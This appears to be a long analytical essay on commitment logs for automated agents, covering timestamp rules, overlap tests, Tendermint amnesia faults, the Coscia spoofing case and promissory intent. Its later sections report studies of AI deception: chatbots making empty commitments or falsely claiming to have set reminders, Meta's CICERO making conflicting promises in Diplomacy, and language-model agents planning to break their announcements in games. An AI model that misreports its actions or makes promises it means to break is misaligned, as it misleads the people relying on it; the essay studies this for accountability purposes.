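Every rule treats the two versions of S alike because the log contains the same entries, so the choice of rule determines who bears the loss. Using log time places the loss on S, which knew it was offline, rather than on A, which had no way to know that S had signed anything.

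S's loss is also fairly small, because it still has the machine and can keep its promise to A. S would be in serious trouble only if it had acted on the unlogged revocation, for example by promising the machine to B over a local connection at 11:00. Once that promise reached the log, the finding would be equivocation, even though S had made an honest mistake. S could have avoided that finding by making its promise to B conditional on the revocation reaching the log before A's deposit.

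A grace period gives S time to look for a better offer after A has paid. With a six-hour period, S could wait until nearly 16:30 and then log a revocation dated just before 10:30. If better offers arrive at random and average one a day, the chance of at least one within a grace period of *G* hours is 1 − e^(−*G*/24). That is 8% for two hours, 22% for six and 63% for a full day. The two-hour period in the table stopped S only because S waited until 13:00. If S had acted on the noon offer at once, it could have successfully backdated its revocation to 10:15.

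Readers also have to wait for the grace period to end before they can rely on anything in the log, even when every agent is honest and online. The grace period doesn't help an agent that stays offline past its end. The SEC's two-day limit on option reports worked much like a grace period, and Heron and Lie still found signs of backdating in the reports that executives filed on the second day.

The hourly confirmations described earlier would better protect S when it is offline. If S wrote in its entry that A's deposit counts only within an hour of S's last confirmation, A would know from 09:00 not to pay. S could let the booking lapse by staying silent until noon, but this would give S no new power, since S could already revoke until A paid.

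A short grace period still makes sense for a duty to report. If the rules require S to log a private revocation promptly, they could excuse a delay when S logs it within an hour of reconnecting. S would avoid a penalty for lateness, but the revocation would still take effect only from the time it was logged.

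## Judging whether two promises were in force together

With a rule for which date counts, a reader can put the entries in order and judge S. The reader should follow fixed steps so that two readers with the same entries reach the same finding and S can apply the same steps itself before it signs a new promise.

### The procedure

Given S's promises to A and B and every entry that refers to them, the reader should:

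1. Confirm that one agent owes both promises. Each signature must match a key that belonged to that agent when the log recorded the entry.
2. Work out when each promise was in force. A promise ends when the debtor keeps it, when it expires, or when a release, revocation or replacement takes effect, whichever comes first. An entry without the required signature ends nothing.
3. Widen each start and end by the possible clock error. If one log recorded all the entries, their positions settle the order and this step changes nothing.
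4. Test whether the two periods overlap.
5. Test whether S could have kept each promise by itself, and then whether it could have kept both.
6. Check whether the terms or the creditor allowed the ending.
7. Read off the finding:

| Could S keep both? | Did the periods overlap? | Was the ending allowed? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any answer | Any answer | No conflict between the promises |
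| No | Yes | Any answer | Equivocation |
| No | No | Yes | Legitimate revision |
| No | No | No | Open breach |
| No | Unclear | Any answer | The order cannot be established |

Blockchain software already applies a mechanical test of this kind to votes. According to Cosmos, a network of linked blockchains, two votes prove double voting if they have the same voter, height, round and type but name different blocks. The height is a block's position in the chain, and a round is one attempt to agree on that block. The voter must also have been entitled to vote at that height, and both signatures must be valid. The test needs no dates, because an honest voter never casts two such votes. But S can honestly promise the machine twice if the first promise has ended, so a test for promises must also establish when each one ended.

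Let *s* be the moment a promise comes into force and *e* the moment it ends. The promise is in force from *s* up to, but not including, *e*. If promise 1 is to A and promise 2 is to B, they overlap if

max(*s*₁, *s*₂) < min(*e*₁, *e*₂).

In words, the later start comes before the earlier end. When the times are uncertain, write *s*⁻ and *s*⁺ for the earliest and latest possible start, and *e*⁻ and *e*⁺ for the earliest and latest possible end. Then:

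- the promises certainly overlapped if max(*s*₁⁺, *s*₂⁺) < min(*e*₁⁻, *e*₂⁻);
- they certainly did not overlap if max(*s*₁⁻, *s*₂⁻) ≥ min(*e*₁⁺, *e*₂⁺);
- otherwise the question is open.

In a typical double booking, S makes the promise to A first, and the promise to B ends later. Whether the two promises are in force together then depends only on when the promise to A ends and when the promise to B starts.

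Whether S could keep both promises depends on when it has to act. If promise 1 needs *q*₁ machines, promise 2 needs *q*₂, and S has *Q*, the promises conflict when the hours of use overlap and *q*₁ + *q*₂ > *Q*. If the promises are conditional, they conflict only if both conditions can be met together. S can promise its machines for Friday to A if A pays by noon, and to B if A doesn't, without conflict.

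Comparing promises two at a time can miss a conflict. If S owns two machines and promises one each to A, B and C for Friday, it can keep any two of the promises but not all three. The reader should therefore add up all of S's promises for Friday that are in force at each point in the log. The fault arises when S makes the third promise, which conflicts with the first two taken together.

Testing each promise by itself prevents false accusations. Suppose S promises A a machine that S sold last month. S can't keep that promise, so it can't keep both that promise and any other. A program that skipped this test would report an equivocation between the impossible promise and every other promise S has in force. The finding should instead record that S made one impossible promise.

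Each finding should also name the last checkpoint it covers, because readers who have different log entries can reach different results. In an example from King and colleagues, a shipper delivers late and notifies only the customer. The customer can tell that the merchant missed its deadline, but the merchant can't, because it never receives the shipper's message.

### Six cases

At 09:00 on Tuesday, S promises A the machine for Friday if A pays by 12:00. S later promises B the machine for the same hours on Friday, without conditions. Suppose that S has no right to revoke and that A never pays. In every case except case 5, one log holds all the entries.

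| Case | Promise to B | What ended the promise to A | Overlap | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12:10 | Expiry at 12:00 | None | Legitimate revision |
| 2 | 11:50 | Expiry at 12:00 | 10 minutes | Equivocation |
| 3 | 11:50 | A's release at 11:45 | None | Legitimate revision |
| 4 | 11:50 | S's revocation at 11:45 | None | Open breach |
| 5 | 11:50:01 | S's revocation in another log at 11:49:58, with both times accurate to 2 seconds | At most 1 second | The order cannot be established |
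| 6 | 11:50 | S's revocation, logged at 11:55 and dated 11:40 | 5 minutes | Equivocation |

In case 1, S's promise to A covered the time up to noon but not noon itself, so S could have promised B the machine as early as 12:00 exactly.

In case 2, B held a promise for ten minutes that A could have made impossible to keep, and the promise included no warning of this. If A had paid at 11:55, S would have owed Friday to both customers. S might object that A never paid, so the two customers never had a claim to the same hours, but at 11:50 nobody knew that A would not pay.

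Cases 3 and 4 have the same times and differ only in who signed the ending. B is equally safe in both, but A is less safe when S revokes, because the revocation took away the last fifteen minutes in which A could have paid. A may have a claim for that.

Case 5 uses the times and accuracies from the earlier example of two timestamps, so either entry could have come first. In either order, S broke its promise to A, because it had no right to revoke it. Any overlap lasted at most a second. The only open question is whether the breach was also an equivocation.

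Case 6 shows what S could gain from a false date. If the revocation took effect at 11:40, it would come before the promise to B, and the finding would be open breach. Under the two-date rule, the revocation takes effect when the log records it, so S owed the machine to both customers from 11:50 to 11:55.

### How much clock error to allow

Some readers, such as a program deciding whether to trade with S, will want a yes or no in cases like the fifth. Such a reader has to choose a tolerance in seconds, and accuses S if the recorded times put the promise to B before the revocation by more than that tolerance.

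Suppose each clock is equally likely to be wrong by any amount up to 2 seconds in either direction, and the two errors are independent. Together they can shift the recorded gap by up to 4 seconds. The chance of a shift of more than *x* seconds in one direction is (4 − *x*)²/32, for *x* between 0 and 4. Now compare an S that revokes and immediately afterwards promises the machine to B with an S that promises the machine to B three seconds before it revokes:

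| Tolerance | Chance of accusing the S that revoked first | Chance of missing the S that promised too early |
|---|---|---|
| −4 seconds | 100% | 0% |
| −2 seconds | 88% | 0% |
| 0 | 50% | 3% |
| 2 seconds | 13% | 28% |
| 4 seconds | 0% | 72% |

A tolerance of −4 seconds means accusing S unless the records put the revocation at least 4 seconds earlier. This catches every overlap, but it also means accusing every agent that switches customers quickly. With a tolerance of 4 seconds, no agent that revoked first is accused, but most three-second overlaps are missed.

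The right choice depends partly on how common equivocation is. Suppose a log holds 1,000 such quick switches and 10 of them are equivocations. With a tolerance of 0, the reader would wrongly accuse about 495 agents and catch all or nearly all of the 10 equivocations. With 2 seconds, the reader would wrongly accuse about 124 and catch 7. With 4 seconds, the reader would wrongly accuse nobody and catch 3.

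The procedure avoids this choice by using both extremes. It finds equivocation only if the records show an overlap of more than 4 seconds, clears S only if they show a gap of at least 4 seconds, and leaves anything in between open. If S waits eight seconds after revoking the first promise before making the second, it is always cleared, because clock errors can shrink the recorded gap to no less than four seconds. In general, waiting for twice the combined error is enough. For the same reason, an overlap longer than eight seconds is always found. Changing the tolerance only trades one kind of mistake for the other, but better clocks narrow the open range from both sides.

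S can also remove the doubt without waiting by putting the hash of its revocation in the promise to B. One family of blockchains requires a reason of this kind for every change of vote, and it has had a lot of trouble when votes didn't include the reason.

### When a change needs a reason

*SoK* (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026) describes Tendermint, a protocol that keeps the computers running a blockchain in agreement. The voting computers, called validators, choose one block at each height, which can take several rounds. In each round, a validator first casts a prevote. If it sees prevotes for the same block from more than two-thirds of the voting power, it casts a second vote for that block, called a precommit. The developers call such a set of prevotes a "polka". A block becomes final once it has precommits from more than two-thirds of the voting power.

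After precommitting, the validator "locks" on the block. It may then prevote for a different block only if that block has had a polka in the same round as the lock or a later one. If it locked on block X in round 3, it may switch to block Y if Y had a polka in round 5, but not if Y's only polka was in round 2. The lock stops two blocks from becoming final in different rounds. Once X is final, so many honest validators have locked on it that Y can't collect enough prevotes.

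A validator that switches without a polka commits a fault called "amnesia", because it acts as if it had forgotten its lock. Amnesia is much harder to prove than double signing. Two signed votes from the same round are enough to prove double signing, but in amnesia the two votes come from different rounds, and an honest validator could have cast both.

In a network of four validators with equal power, a polka needs prevotes from three of them. Suppose validator V precommits X in round 3 and prevotes for Y in round 6. If three validators prevoted for Y in round 5, V was free to switch. If only two did, and Y had no other polka, V broke the rule. V's own votes are the same in both cases, so investigators need votes from all the validators to tell which happened, according to the documentation for CometBFT, the current version of the Tendermint software. The documentation also says that the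 protocol doesn't punish this violation, known as amnesia.

Collecting votes may not settle the matter either, because dishonest validators can hide theirs. *Bitcoin Staking* (2024) constructs a history in which they withhold some of their prevotes from the honest validators. They can then give outsiders the same proof that would identify a culprit in another history, but in this one it implicates an honest validator. After an amnesia attack, Tendermint therefore can't always produce proof that is safe to act on.

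Tendermint's *ADR 056* (2020), a design record, describes an attempt to shift the burden of proof to the accused validator. A validator that had precommitted different blocks in different rounds of the same height got a trial period, measured in blocks, to produce the votes that had released its lock. Those votes had to come from more than two-thirds of the voting power and predate its later vote. An honest validator was supposed to save them whenever it switched blocks. If the accused validator didn't answer within the trial period, the others could record the accusation on the chain with the space for the proof left empty.

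The scheme allowed no trial period when a validator signed a vote for a later round and then one for an earlier round, because no polka could excuse that order. It determined the order from the timestamps in the votes, which validators write themselves. CometBFT still places no bounds on these timestamps and expects validators to report their clocks honestly. A validator that forged an old vote could therefore escape the test by dating the vote to match its round.

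The developers built the scheme and then removed it before releasing version 0.34. They thought it needed more review, and considered the attack difficult and unlikely. They could instead have stored every vote from any height that needed more than one round and left each application to investigate and punish the attackers, but they decided this was too much to ask for a temporary measure. Without such storage, the software discards votes from other rounds once a block is final, and most of the evidence disappears. Users' software can still detect an attack and refuse the forged block, provided it has at least one honest source to compare with.

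Another way is to put the reason, or a reference to it, in the vote. Josef Widder, who was helping Informal Systems design such software, reports in *Accountability and Incentives for Consensus* that one extra field for a round number would make amnesia provable without extra steps or a loss of speed. The proof would appear only when two conflicting blocks had both become final. In their survey, Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi discuss a similar idea from 2022, in which each prevote would include information about the proposal that prompted it. The idea doesn't specify what information to include or how others would recognise an unjustified vote, and they list the problem as open.

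A commitment log can adopt the same idea more easily, because its entries already have room for references. If S has already promised machine M1 for certain hours, each new promise for those hours should name the entry that ended the old one. If the old promise expired, S can name that promise and a checkpoint from after its expiry. B can then check that the old promise ended before relying on the new one, even if the record of its ending is in another log. If the promise to B in case 5 had contained the hash of S's revocation, it would have been certain that the revocation came first, and the finding would have been open breach.

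A reason for dropping a promise is still weaker if the agent could have produced it alone. A validator can't produce a polka alone, because a polka consists of other validators' votes. Similarly, S can't sign A's release. But S can write its own revocation at any time, so citing one only shows that S broke its promise openly.

### Who has to prove the order

Cosmos' *Fork accountability*, a specification for identifying who caused a blockchain to split, aims to detect faulty validators without accusing correct ones. A validator that stays silent can always claim that it never received the messages it should have answered. Nobody can refute this on a network with unpredictable delays, so the specification treats silence as unpunishable.

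In a commitment log, the burden of proof can fall on whoever holds the evidence. The accuser should have to show two promises signed by S that were, by their own terms, in force together and that S could not both keep. Then S should have to produce whatever ended the earlier promise. S knows which log records the ending and has good reason to present it. To prove that no ending exists, A or B would have to search every log S might have used.

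S needs a fixed period to respond, as in the Tendermint scheme, perhaps a day. If it produces nothing, the finding is equivocation. S has less to do than the validators did, because they had to save other validators' votes in case somebody accused them, while S only has to point to an entry in a log. If an entry ending the first promise turns up later, with proof that it came before the second promise, the reader should correct the finding.

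If S produces a genuine ending for its promise to A, but it remains unclear whether that ending came before the promise to B, the accuser hasn't proved equivocation, and it shouldn't be recorded as proved. S should still bear the practical consequences of the doubt, because S alone chose when to make the promise to B and could have waited a few seconds or mentioned the revocation. In case 5, for example, A keeps any claim it has because of the unauthorised revocation, and B keeps its promise of the machine. If B has to pay somebody to investigate the order of events, S should reimburse B.

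A dishonest S could exploit this rule by always revoking in a second log within seconds of making its new promise. It would gain little from any single switch, because the possible overlap is so short. But a long run of open findings should count as some evidence against S, and research on missing votes suggests how to weigh it. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi describe a 2025 design by Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues for identifying validators that stall a blockchain by withholding votes. Each validator keeps signed records of which messages arrived and when. These records count against a validator for a missing vote only if they show that the messages requiring the vote must have reached it and that it could have had no excuse, such as a lock on another block.

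A single blamed round isn't enough for a penalty. The design divides recent rounds into groups, and a validator is accused only if most of the records blame it in more than a set share of the groups. An accusation takes effect once more than half of the validators support it. The design provably never convicts an honest validator, as long as dishonest ones make up less than half of the total and the network is unreliable less than half of the time. It is slow, because each round has to last twelve times the longest expected message delay.

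Readers of a commitment log could likewise compare S's share of open findings with that of other agents using the same logs. If 2% of the other agents' switches are open and 60% of S's are, slow clocks no longer explain S's higher share well. Whether the pattern shows bad faith is a separate question.

### Promises that could never be kept

AI agents often fail the single test in step 5. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that promise to do something later. They call such a promise an empty commitment when the agent's tools and setup give it no way to do what it promised. For example, a chatbot that answers "I will remind you tomorrow" may be unable to act until the user writes again.

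A promise can be empty in three ways. The agent may lack the ability, as when it promises an email but has no email tool. It may not be running at the promised time. Or it may promise that a colleague will call when it can't pass the request to anyone. The researchers also count two related failures. In one, the agent has the right tool but never uses it, as when it promises a reminder and doesn't schedule one. In the other, it claims to have already set the reminder when it hasn't.

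The study used 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries and things to remember for next time. Just over half came from templates, and the rest from voice-assistant commands and customer-support messages. Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters answered them in five setups: no tools, basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and the basic tools plus either a scheduler, a memory or a ticket system. Each model worked both as a general assistant and as a support agent, with and without a paragraph stating what its setup allowed. This produced 23,440 replies.

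As general assistants without the paragraph or any tools, the models failed in 45.9% of replies, ranging from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Ministral 3 14B. The overall rate was 32.8% with basic tools, 28.8% with a memory, 23.7% with tickets and 14.8% with a scheduler. Failure rates also varied widely by type of request. Without tools, and counting both roles, the models failed on 51.7% of the template requests, 26.2% of the voice commands and 12.0% of the support messages.

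The researchers also tested GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, which failed in 4.4% of replies without tools and never claimed an action it hadn't taken. It also judged all the replies, including its own, so this figure is less reliable than the others.

They tested three remedies on the open-weight models:

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Extra refusals of feasible requests with a scheduler |
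|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | None |
| State what the setup allows | 25.0% | 14.7% | 1.9 points |
| Instruct the model to use the tool or decline | 5.3% | 10.4% | 8.8 points |
| Check each reply and rewrite the faulty ones | 3.4% | 2.3% | 0.8 points |

Stating the facts nearly halved the failures where the models had no way to act later, which suggests that many of the empty promises came from lacking information about the setup. Stating them made no difference to failures where a scheduler existed. Rewriting worked best, but it only corrected the model's reply, and the user still got no reminder.

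The checker that found the failures involved the same trade-off as reading logs with uncertain clocks. Against 400 human labels, it found 92% of the failures, but 31% of the replies it flagged were not failures. Tang and colleagues calculate that even if every such disagreement were a false alarm, and the failures the checker missed were ignored, the models would still have failed in at least 31.5% of replies without tools. False alarms were far more common in ordinary conversation. In a sample of chats from 2023 and 2024, people confirmed only 7 of the 49 empty commitments the checker flagged. Most of the others were promises inside stories or emails the user had asked the chatbot to write, or descriptions of what it was about to do in the same reply.

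A false alarm does little harm if it only causes a chatbot's reply to be rewritten, but it would do much more if it led to a public finding against S. A checker of this quality is therefore not enough on its own to justify such a finding.

Tang and colleagues could decide whether a promise was empty because they knew exactly which tools each model had. Readers of a log don't know which tools S has, but S could include a reservation number from the machine's scheduler in its entry as evidence. The number would show that S had taken a step toward keeping the promise, and if the scheduler doesn't allow double bookings, S couldn't also reserve the same hours for B. Readers should also check that the reserved hours match the promised ones. The study's checker only confirmed that the model had called a suitable tool, so a reminder set for the wrong day would have passed.

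### Software error and intent

The findings don't depend on intent, but experience with validators suggests that faulty programs will cause more double bookings than cheating. Widder reports that attacks are rare, and that double votes in working blockchains have come from misconfiguration. Operators often keep copies of a validator's key on several machines so that one can take over if another fails. If they set this up badly, two machines may sign different votes in the same round. The software can't distinguish this from an attack, because the signed votes look the same.

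CometBFT gives signers a simple rule to prevent double votes. The signer saves the height, round and type of the last message it signed, and refuses to sign anything that doesn't come later in the sequence. A validator that has precommitted in round 3 can't sign anything else for that round, even if another program requests it. But the rule works only if all of a validator's signers share the saved state. Two machines that keep separate records could both follow the rule and still produce a double vote.

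S has the same weakness if two copies of its software take bookings from separate calendars. S should therefore reserve the hours in one shared place before any copy can use the signing key. If a copy can't reach that place, it should make an offer that depends on later confirmation. S will occasionally lose a booking because a customer won't wait.

Widder recommends publishing the evidence of a double vote whatever the cause, and deciding on the penalty separately. He suggests mild penalties, such as withholding a validator's fees for a while or taking a small part of its security deposit. One accidental double vote does little harm, but repeated accidents by several large validators could split or halt the chain, so operators need a reason to repair their systems early. He notes that a penalty may drive small operators away, but that small operators have less reason to set up their machines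 carefully if the penalty is proportional to their deposits.

For excuses, Widder points to how teams usually respond to a technical failure. They apologise, explain what went wrong and describe how they will prevent it from happening again. The community can then decide whether to pardon them. Another participant in the discussion asked how anyone could keep such decisions objective, and Widder agreed that guidelines are needed.

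S should compensate the customer it lets down whether it double-booked by mistake or on purpose, because the customer's loss is the same. Any further penalty can depend on S's explanation. S should record that explanation in its commitment log soon after the double booking comes to light, including the cause and the repair, so that readers can check it against later entries. If S blames two unconnected calendars in October and reports that it has merged them, it can't credibly give the same explanation for another double booking in November.

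## Recognising promises that were never meant to be kept

An agent can pass every test described so far and still use its promises to mislead. Suppose S promises A the machine for Friday and reserves the right to withdraw at any time before A pays. A turns down an offer from another provider, T, which then rents its machine to somebody else. An hour later, before A has paid, S withdraws and offers A the same hours for €300 more. S never had two promises in force at once, and its terms allowed the withdrawal, so the finding is legitimate revision, and it would be the same if S did this to ten customers in a row. But if S planned all this before it signed, the promise was insincere.

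### Intent at the time of the promise

In *Insincere Promises* (2005), the American law professors Ian Ayres and Gregory Klass explain that somebody who makes a promise normally takes on an obligation and also represents that they intend to meet it. If they had no such intention, that representation was false from the start, and they may have committed promissory fraud. Somebody who meant to keep the promise and later changed their mind has at most breached a contract.

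Courts can treat a person's intention as a fact, although it is hard to prove. In the English case *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), company directors said they were seeking loans to improve buildings and expand the business, but they wanted the money to pay pressing debts. A lender sued them for deceit and won.

If S meant on Monday to supply A and changed its mind on Tuesday, Monday's promise was sincere, even if its reason for changing was selfish. The promise was insincere if S had already decided on Monday to drop A, even if S later lost its better offer and supplied A after all. Ayres and Klass accept that promissory fraud can occur without a breach. They also distinguish a promisor who intends not to perform from one who has no intention either way.

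On this account, a promisor can openly disclaim the representation. For example, S could write in its entry that it hasn't decided whether to supply A. Few customers would pay much for such a promise, but it wouldn't mislead anyone. A priced right to withdraw partly achieves the same effect, because A knows that S may withdraw whenever doing so is worth the price.

People sometimes break promises they meant to keep, so to prove that a promise was insincere, courts need evidence beyond the breach of what the promisor intended when making it. Futures exchanges, where people trade contracts to buy or sell goods at a later date, provide a lot of this evidence because computers record every order.

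### Orders placed to be cancelled

A trader who places an order on a futures exchange offers to buy or sell at a stated price, and may lawfully cancel the order until somebody accepts it. But since 2010 American law has prohibited "spoofing", which it defines as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". A cancellation can therefore be lawful or criminal, depending on what the trader intended when placing the order.

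Michael Coscia was the first trader convicted under this provision, according to Cleary Gottlieb (2017), a law firm. On 7 August 2017 the federal appeals court in Chicago unanimously upheld his conviction. His program placed a small order that he wanted to trade and much larger orders on the other side of the market. The court's opinion, by Ripple (2017), in *United States v. Michael Coscia*, describes one round in copper:

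1. The program offered to sell five contracts at 32755 (in the exchange's price units), slightly above the market price.
2. It placed large orders to buy at 32740, 32745 and 32750, which made demand appear to be rising.
3. Somebody bought the five contracts at 32755.
4. The program offered to buy five contracts at 32750, and placed orders to sell 184 contracts at 32770 and 32765, which made supply appear abundant.
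5. Somebody sold it five contracts at 32750, and it cancelled the large orders.

The round took about two-thirds of a second. Over ten weeks in 2011, the program repeated the process tens of thousands of times, placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned Coscia $1.4 million.

The prosecution had no direct evidence of what Coscia was thinking when he placed any one order, so it relied heavily on trading records:

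| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Orders filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% of large orders | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Orders filled, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% of 24,814 large orders | About 52% of his 6,782 small orders |
| Large orders open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
| Average order as a percentage of average trade | About 1,600% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

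High-frequency traders use programs that trade within fractions of a second. An Intercontinental Exchange official testified that traders normally use one order size and have one cancellation rate, whereas Coscia had two of each.

The program's design was also evidence. The program cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, as soon as somebody filled part of one, or once the small order had traded in full. The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy", and that the design was meant to keep the large orders from trading. Regulators had asked Coscia why the small orders lacked similar protection, and he had answered that this was just how the program worked.

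Ripple concluded that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved the intent, but that the evidence together allowed a jury to find it. He distinguished Coscia's large orders from "fill-or-kill" orders, which are also cancelled at once if nobody accepts them, because a trader who places a fill-or-kill order wants it to trade. The Hedge Fund Journal's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* notes that a trader's intent when placing an order is typically the hardest thing to prove in such cases, and that the court relied heavily on the cancellation statistics.

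### The defence's reply

In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Coscia's lawyers Kim, McGill and colleagues (2018) asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, arguing that his orders were real. Other traders had filled more than 8,000 of his large orders at least in part, and Coscia had honoured every trade. The government's witnesses had called each of the three cancellation rules routine. During the same ten weeks, other traders cancelled 90.2% of their orders in full, and more than half of their orders stayed open for less than a second.

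The lawyers also disputed the court's distinction between lawful and unlawful orders. Ripple had written that traders cancel lawful orders only when a later condition is met. The lawyers replied that Coscia's orders were also set to cancel only when one of three conditions was met.

The Supreme Court declined to take the case, but the figures for other traders should be taken seriously because they show that a high cancellation rate in this market is very weak evidence of intent. They don't explain why Coscia's small orders traded so much more often than his large ones. The 8,000 filled orders are also weak evidence for his defence, since they were under 2% of the total.

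The time limit was hardly a condition, because it was certain to arrive, typically within 100 to 450 milliseconds. The rule that cancelled the large orders once the small one had traded is the hardest to explain innocently. A trader who wanted all the orders filled would have had less reason to withdraw the large ones because the small one had succeeded.

### CICERO

A similar argument about intent arose over CICERO, Meta's 2022 system for playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate privately and may break their promises. Mike Lewis, one of its developers, said that CICERO's messages matched the actions it planned when it sent them, but that it sometimes changed its mind. In response, *AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised to help England defend itself there. CICERO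 made the agreement with Germany before the promise to England, so a later change of mind can't explain the conflict between them.

### Announcements that models broke

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models in six one-off games. In one game, each diner chooses a cheap or an expensive dish and the group splits the bill equally. The researchers told the model what it and the other players had announced, then asked what it would actually do. They tested every combination of announcements for groups of three, four and five, and took the model's most common answer from five attempts.

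On average, the models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the explanations for 20,428 broken announcements for awareness. The lowest score meant that the explanation never mentioned the announcement, and the highest meant that it contained strategic reasoning, for example that nobody could see the choice. For most of the models, most explanations scored low.

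These results can't show that the models were insincere, because the researchers assigned the announcements. A model can't have made a promise in good or bad faith if it didn't make the promise itself. Assigning the announcements kept the scenarios identical for every model. Shi and colleagues argue that models that break assigned announcements would probably break their own as well.

Indifference to the announcements could account for much of the 56.6%. Three of the games offer two actions and three offer six, and the scenarios cover every announcement equally often. A player that ignored its announcement would therefore break it in half of the scenarios in the first three games and five-sixths in the others, an average of 66.7%. GPT-5-mini's rate was also 66.7%. The models' instructions were to maximise their own payoff, and included no reason to treat an announcement as binding. The instructions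 also called for only brief reasoning, so a model may have noticed the contradiction without mentioning it.

### Breaks that models had planned

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models chose their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent privately wrote down the action it intended and what it would say, made its announcement, heard all the announcements, and then acted. Afterwards the agents saw what everybody had done and rated how much they trusted each other.

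The sequence of plan, announcement and action distinguishes an insincere announcement from a later change of mind. If the plan was "cheap", the announcement was "cheap" and the action was "expensive", the agent changed its mind. If the plan was already "expensive", the researchers call the break premeditated. Their written description excludes cases where the action matched neither the plan nor the announcement. Their formula doesn't exclude these cases, but this makes no difference in games with only two actions.

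The table gives the results for groups in which all five agents used the same model. The first figure is the share of announcements the agents broke, and the figure in brackets is the share of those breaks that were premeditated:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude-Opus-4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diners split a bill equally | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| A bar is fun only if fewer than half go | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
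| A lake collapses if the group overfishes | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Somebody must volunteer or all may lose | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Contributions grow and everybody shares them | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| The lowest effort sets the group's reward | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Across all eighteen combinations, the agents broke 49% of their announcements and had planned 79% of those breaks. No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Llama broke 10% of its announcements at the lake and 99% at the bar. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the bill-splitting game and 6% in the second, after seeing the results.

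Some promises that agents planned to break harmed nobody when broken. In the bill-splitting game, the Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. All five did better than if they had kept their word, averaging a payoff of 2.99 instead of the 2.00 they would get if everybody ordered the expensive dish. A reader who looked only at plans and announcements would judge the Llama agents the same way as the GPT-5.2 agents, which mostly broke their announcements by ordering the expensive dish.

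In 22% of its turns in the bar game, Claude planned to depart from its announcement but then followed the announcement anyway. In a log, these turns would look like ordinary kept promises.

### Recorded reasoning as evidence

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* found that most models broke announcements without mentioning it, and *When Agents Lie* found that models had usually planned the break in writing. Much of the difference may arise because the first study asked for a brief explanation with the final choice, while the second required a plan before the announcement. A log needs reasoning recorded before the promise to provide evidence about sincerity. S could log a hash of its reasoning just before it signs each promise and reveal the text in a dispute, so that it couldn't write a more flattering version afterwards.

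Shi and colleagues warn in *When Agents Lie* that the agents' plans are self-reports, which may not reflect how the models decided, and that nobody should treat the paper's rates as estimates for deployed systems. The study's instructions may also have encouraged dishonest plans, because they asked the agent separately what it would do and what it would say.

Agents would probably write their plans differently if they knew a creditor might read them. An owner who wanted S to mislead customers could tell it to leave any sign of this out of its plans, which is another reason to give little weight to a plan that looks honest. A plan that looks incriminating also needs careful reading, since "I'll supply A unless the machine fails" is an honest plan if the entry includes the same exception.

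An agent's lack of awareness doesn't make its promise any more useful to A. An agent that signs promises and then acts as if it had never made them may not intend to deceive, but it doesn't intend to keep them either.

### What a log can measure

Even without access to S's reasoning, readers can look for patterns in what S has promised and revoked:

| Measure | How to calculate it | A possible innocent explanation |
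|---|---|---|
| Revocation rate | Revoked promises divided by all promises that have ended | S works in a trade where plans often change |
| Time to revocation | Time from promise to revocation, as a share of the time until S has to perform | S revoked early to give the creditor longer to find a replacement |
| Revocation after reliance | Share of revocations that come soon after the creditor has acted on the promise | S checks the machine thoroughly only once a customer has committed itself |

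The rate should leave out promises still in force. Otherwise S could lower its rate by logging many promises for next year. Readers should also calculate separate rates for different kinds of promise. Coscia's overall cancellation rate would not have stood out much among high-frequency traders, but the gap between his cancellation rates for large and small orders did. If S keeps 95% of its promises to regular customers and 40% of those to customers who have another offer, a single overall rate would hide the difference.

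Time to revocation is ambiguous by itself, because it doesn't show whether anyone acted on the promise before it was revoked. Coscia cancelled his orders within milliseconds because they had already influenced other traders. An agent that revokes a promise within a minute because it spotted a typing error has done almost no harm if nobody has acted on it yet.

Revocation after reliance measures this directly. Suppose the hours just after creditors act on S's promises make up 10% of the time those promises are in force. If the timing of S's revocations is unrelated to its creditors' actions, about one revocation in ten should fall within those hours. If six out of ten do, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce six or more in only about one in 7,000 sets of ten revocations. This test requires the log to record what the creditor did. The log would normally include a payment,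 but it would include A's refusal of T's offer only if A or T logged it. A therefore has a reason to log the refusal and name S's promise in the entry.

Readers can also check what S did next. In the opening example, S offered the same hours again at a higher price. If the machine had really broken down, S couldn't have offered those hours to anyone.

### From revocations to a probability

Suppose honest agents revoke 5% of their promises, insincere agents revoke 60%, and one agent in a hundred is insincere. (These figures are invented, because nobody has yet measured them for AI agents.) If agent S has revoked four of its last ten promises, the probability that it is insincere is about 54%, assuming each promise is revoked independently of the others.

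For an honest agent, the probability of a particular sequence with four revocations and six kept promises is 0.05⁴ × 0.95⁶. For an insincere agent it is 0.6⁴ × 0.4⁶. Dividing the second by the first gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the record favours insincerity:

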